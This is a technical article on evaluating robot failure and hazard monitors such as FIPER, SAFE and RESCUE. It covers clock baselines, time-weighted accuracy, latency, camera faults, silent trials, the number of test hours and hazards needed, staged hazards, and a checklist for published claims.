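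At a quarter of the time limit, FIPER scored 55% on sorting, 60% on stacking, 53% on PushT and 67% on rope folding. Chair pushing has no score because too few of its successful episodes were still running. The sorting and stacking scores are better than chance, but the PushT score (95% interval 48 to 59%) and the rope-folding score, which comes from only 20 episodes, may not be.

The ranking of monitors can also change. On the sorting task, Li and colleagues compared FIPER, its two component scores, two rival monitors and the clock. Between the ranking over whole episodes and the ranking at the quarter mark, 14 of the 15 pairs reversed order. The evidence for a reversal is weaker without the clock, but a team that chose a monitor by its accuracy over whole episodes could still pick the wrong one.

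SAFE already guarded against differences in length by scoring each attempt only up to the length of the shortest attempt at the same task. On SAFE's released episodes of ten simulated tasks, this lowered the clock's AUROC from 100% to 59%. It stayed above 50% because the tasks differ in both length and failure rate. A predictor given only the task and the failure rate of other attempts at it reached 84%. This predictor couldn't work on new tasks, which SAFE's main results cover, but its result is a good reason to ask for a separate score for each task.

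### Giving credit for early alarms

Römer and colleagues proposed another remedy, the time-weighted accuracy in the FIPER table. It works like balanced accuracy, except that a caught failure earns less than full credit if the alarm comes late:

credit = 1 − time of the alarm / time limit

An alarm a quarter of the way through gets a credit of 0.75, and one at the end gets 0. The final score is the average of two numbers: the mean credit over all failures and the share of successes without an alarm. On PushT, the clock's alarms came on average about 89% of the way through the time limit, so its score dropped from 97.1% to 52.5%, slightly below FIPER's 55.4%. The clock did not score significantly above FIPER on any of the five tasks.

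The protection is incomplete. A clock set with knowledge of the test episodes could have reached 57.0% on PushT and 64.6% on stacking, more than FIPER on both. The measure also counts time from the start of the attempt rather than back from the harm. If the pot falls 10 seconds into a 60-second attempt, an alarm at 12 seconds, after the soup has spilled, still earns a credit of 0.8.

### Changing only the rule for ending an episode

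To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran an experiment with a plan fixed in advance, using NVIDIA's robot policy GR00T N1.7 in 816 new simulated episodes of four tasks. When every episode ran to a fixed length, the clock's balanced accuracy was 50.0%. It rose to 96.5% (95% interval 94.6 to 98.1%) when they cut the same episodes off at the first success. The clock then flagged every failure and raised false alarms in 7.0% of the successes.

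Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rules made this outcome nearly certain. Failed episodes always ran to the time limit, and the clock's threshold came from the lengths of successful ones. The experiment adds evidence that a current policy usually succeeds well before the limit.

A larger test, with 1,248 episodes of two tasks, measured how much camera images improve a monitor. A monitor that read the robot's position and past commands had an AUROC of 77.2% at a quarter of the time limit. Adding a measure of how unfamiliar the image looked raised this to 77.5%. The gain of 0.35 percentage points was probably real but far below the 2 points the researchers had set as a useful improvement. The test used only one number from each image, so a better visual monitor might add more. The monitor without the image measure also had some visual information indirectly, because the policy uses the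 camera to choose its commands.

None of these results shows that FIPER detects failures by waiting until most successful attempts would have ended. On PushT, fewer than 1% of its correct alarms came after 95% of the successful attempts had ended, and its low balanced accuracy there came from false alarms. Li and colleagues did not rerun SAFE's trained monitors. Their labels record only whether the robot eventually completed its task, so the audit can't be used to determine whether any monitor warns before a physical hazard, or whether stopping the robot would help.

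### Delays and camera faults

Measuring lead time takes more care than measuring elapsed time, because people who review a recording often disagree about when a hazard began. Li and colleagues suggest recording an earliest and a latest possible start. A warning counts only if it reaches the robot, with enough time left to stop, before the earliest start. If the monitor predicts hazards within a set horizon, the latest start must also fall within that horizon, measured from the image that triggered the alarm. Together, these rules limit the period in which a useful image can arrive:

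usable period = horizon − stopping time − delay − uncertainty about the start

Suppose the monitor looks 2 seconds ahead, the arm needs 0.4 seconds to brake, the delay is 0.15 seconds, and the reviewers place the start within half a second of each other. Subtracting the last three figures from the first leaves a usable period of 0.95 seconds. If the reviewers are 1.1 seconds apart, as the two annotators of *HomeSafe-Bench* were on average, the period shrinks to 0.35 seconds. With a one-second horizon and reviewers half a second apart, no image could produce a warning that counts. The rule is deliberately strict, but a team that relaxes it should publish the rule it used instead.

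The delay can vary, and an average can hide the longest delays. Li and colleagues replayed recorded images to a monitor for four hours, at five images a second. The monitor typically delivered a score within 5 milliseconds, but it missed a 200-millisecond deadline for 11 of the 72,001 images, and the longest delay was 464 milliseconds. At the closing speed of 2.6 m/s in the braking example, the robot and a person would come 1.2 meters closer in those 464 milliseconds.

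They also simulated camera faults. When they replaced the image with a black one without notifying the monitor, its verdict changed in 28% of 546 cases. When the monitor received a signal that the image was missing and fell back on the robot's other sensors, the verdict changed in 2.6%. This kind of test needs only recordings, so a team can run it before the monitor controls a robot.

### Running silently beside the robot

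In a silent trial, the monitor runs on the real robot but can't interrupt it. It scores every movement and records when it would have raised an alarm. Li and colleagues recommend starting with such a trial and testing the robot's response separately. The policy, the monitor and the threshold have to stay fixed, because changing any of them can change the error rates.

When a working monitor stops the arm, there is often no way to tell whether the alarm was justified. In a silent trial, the monitor logs its alarms but doesn't stop the arm, so the recording shows what would have happened. The trial also shows how often false alarms occur during ordinary work, without disturbing the workers.

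The robot may hurt someone during a silent trial, so the team has to leave every existing safeguard switched on and remove the worst outcomes, for example by having the robot carry cold water instead of hot soup. The trial will still differ from real use, because after a real alarm the robot retreats and tries again from a position it might never reach in a silent trial. In *WAtcher*'s simulated trials, the policy often proposed a similar hazardous movement after a retreat, which adds alarms that would not occur in a silent trial.

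The log determines what the team can calculate afterward. It should contain:

- the score of every decision, not just those that triggered an alarm
- the times at which the image arrived, the score was ready and the alarm reached the robot
- the versions of the policy and the monitor, and the threshold
- the hours of operation, and the hours with people within reach
- video from before and after each alarm, and from periods without one

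Reviewing random samples of recordings helps to find missed hazards, but it is inefficient. If a hazard occurs once in 1,000 hours, a reviewer who watches 100 random hours has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. Reviewers should also check moments that other sensors flag, such as a sudden force on the arm, an emergency stop or the sound of something breaking.

### How many hours and how many hazards

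Suppose the target is fewer than one false alarm per eight hours. If a monitor's true rate is exactly one per eight hours and its false alarms occur independently, the chance of observing none in T hours is e^(−T/8), which for 24 hours is e^(−3), or 5%. A team that observes 24 hours of ordinary work without a false alarm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below the target.

The detection rate works in a similar way. A monitor that catches 90% of hazards has a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of catching 29 in a row. If it catches all 29, the team can say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90%. Each error makes the test longer:

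| Errors during the test | Hours needed to show under one false alarm per 8 hours | Hazards needed to show 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 29 |
| 1 | 38 | 46 |
| 2 | 51 | 61 |

Collecting enough hazards is harder than collecting enough hours. At one hazard per 1,000 robot-hours, 29 hazards take about 29,000 hours, or more than three years of one robot running day and night. A hundred robots working eight hours a day would need about five weeks, provided that they all use the same software and work in similar places. To show 99% detection, the monitor would have to catch 299 hazards without a miss, which would take about 299,000 hours.

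A good monitor can easily fail these tests. One that catches 95% of hazards has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. One that raises an average of one false alarm every 24 hours, a third of the target rate, has only a 37% chance of getting through a 24-hour test without any. Before starting, a team should therefore choose a longer test that allows a few errors. It must not keep restarting the 24-hour test after each false alarm, because a monitor that averages one false alarm every eight hours has a 5% chance of passing each attempt and a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

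The test hours also have to cover varied conditions. If steam on the camera causes most of the false alarms, 24 hours without cooking prove little. Each burst of alarms should count as one, because the calculation assumes that one alarm doesn't make the next more likely.

Even a monitor that meets both targets may be a nuisance. If it detects 90% of hazards, hazards occur once per 1,000 hours, and it raises one false alarm every eight hours, it will raise about 139 false alarms for each true one. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one per 1,100 hours, and demonstrating that rate takes about 3,300 hours without a false alarm.

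In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a monitor that starts automatic recovery caught 15 of 18 failures in 40 real trials of a packing task, with no false triggers. By the same arithmetic, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 59 to 96%, and it could trigger falsely in up to 7% of trials. At that rate, a household robot doing 50 tasks a day would be interrupted nearly four times a day.

### What staged hazards can replace

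A team can avoid most of the 29,000 hours by causing hazards on purpose. If setting up a dropped pot takes ten minutes, 29 drops take less than five hours. A doll can stand in for the child and a foam blade for the knife. The tests also need runs without a monitor to show how many of the staged scenes are really dangerous. In the tests by Shan and colleagues, 43 of 60 such runs ended in a hazard.

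Staged tests can measure the detection rate and lead time for hazards the team can name and reproduce. They also test the whole chain from the camera to the brakes, which replaying a recording can't do. But detecting 29 drops of the same pot from the same gripper shows only that the monitor can detect that drop. Each kind of hazard needs its own series of tests, with varied objects, lighting and positions.

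The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of hazards. Suppose a monitor catches every collision but only half of all slips. It would catch 90% of hazards in a staged test with 80% collisions and 20% slips, but only 60% in real homes if those proportions were reversed.

Staged tests can't measure how often hazards occur or how often the monitor raises a false alarm during ordinary work, so both rates have to come from silent trials. Natural footage can include hazards that nobody has thought of, which staged tests can't, but it contains few examples of each. Ramachandra and Jones used only unstaged events in *Street Scene*, and three kinds, such as jaywalking, made up 139 of the 205 anomalies in their test videos, while three other kinds occurred only once each.

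A team should therefore report results for staged and natural hazards separately. Li and colleagues plan to do this in a test of outdated camera information, and to use only sessions in which nobody staged the problem to estimate how often it occurs. The team can then estimate precision by combining the detection rate from staged hazards with the false-alarm rate and base rate from ordinary work, as in the calculation of 139 false alarms above.

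Showing that alarms prevent harm requires another experiment. Li and colleagues propose randomly choosing the attempts in which the monitor can interrupt the robot. In the others, the monitor stays silent or a clock triggers the same response. The comparison with doing nothing is essential. In *RESCUE*, even a monitor with deliberately reversed scores did better than random alarms at the same rate in all four test sets, but it never did better than leaving the robot alone.

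### A checklist for published claims

1. Do the labels record physical hazards, or only whether the robot completed its task?
2. What share of the test cases was hazardous, and what is the precision at the base rate you expect?
3. How many false alarms occur per hour of ordinary work, at a threshold that the researchers chose before seeing the test data?
4. Does each hazard count once, and does each burst of alarms count as one?
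5. Does the lead time include the monitor's own delay, and does it end at the harm rather than at the end of the episode?
6. How well would a clock score on the same episodes, and how does the monitor score on each task separately?
7. How many hazards and how many hours lie behind the result, and what is the worst rate they leave open?
8. Are the results for staged, generated and natural hazards separate?
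9. Did the alarms actually control the robot, and did that work better than doing nothing and than interrupting equally often at random?
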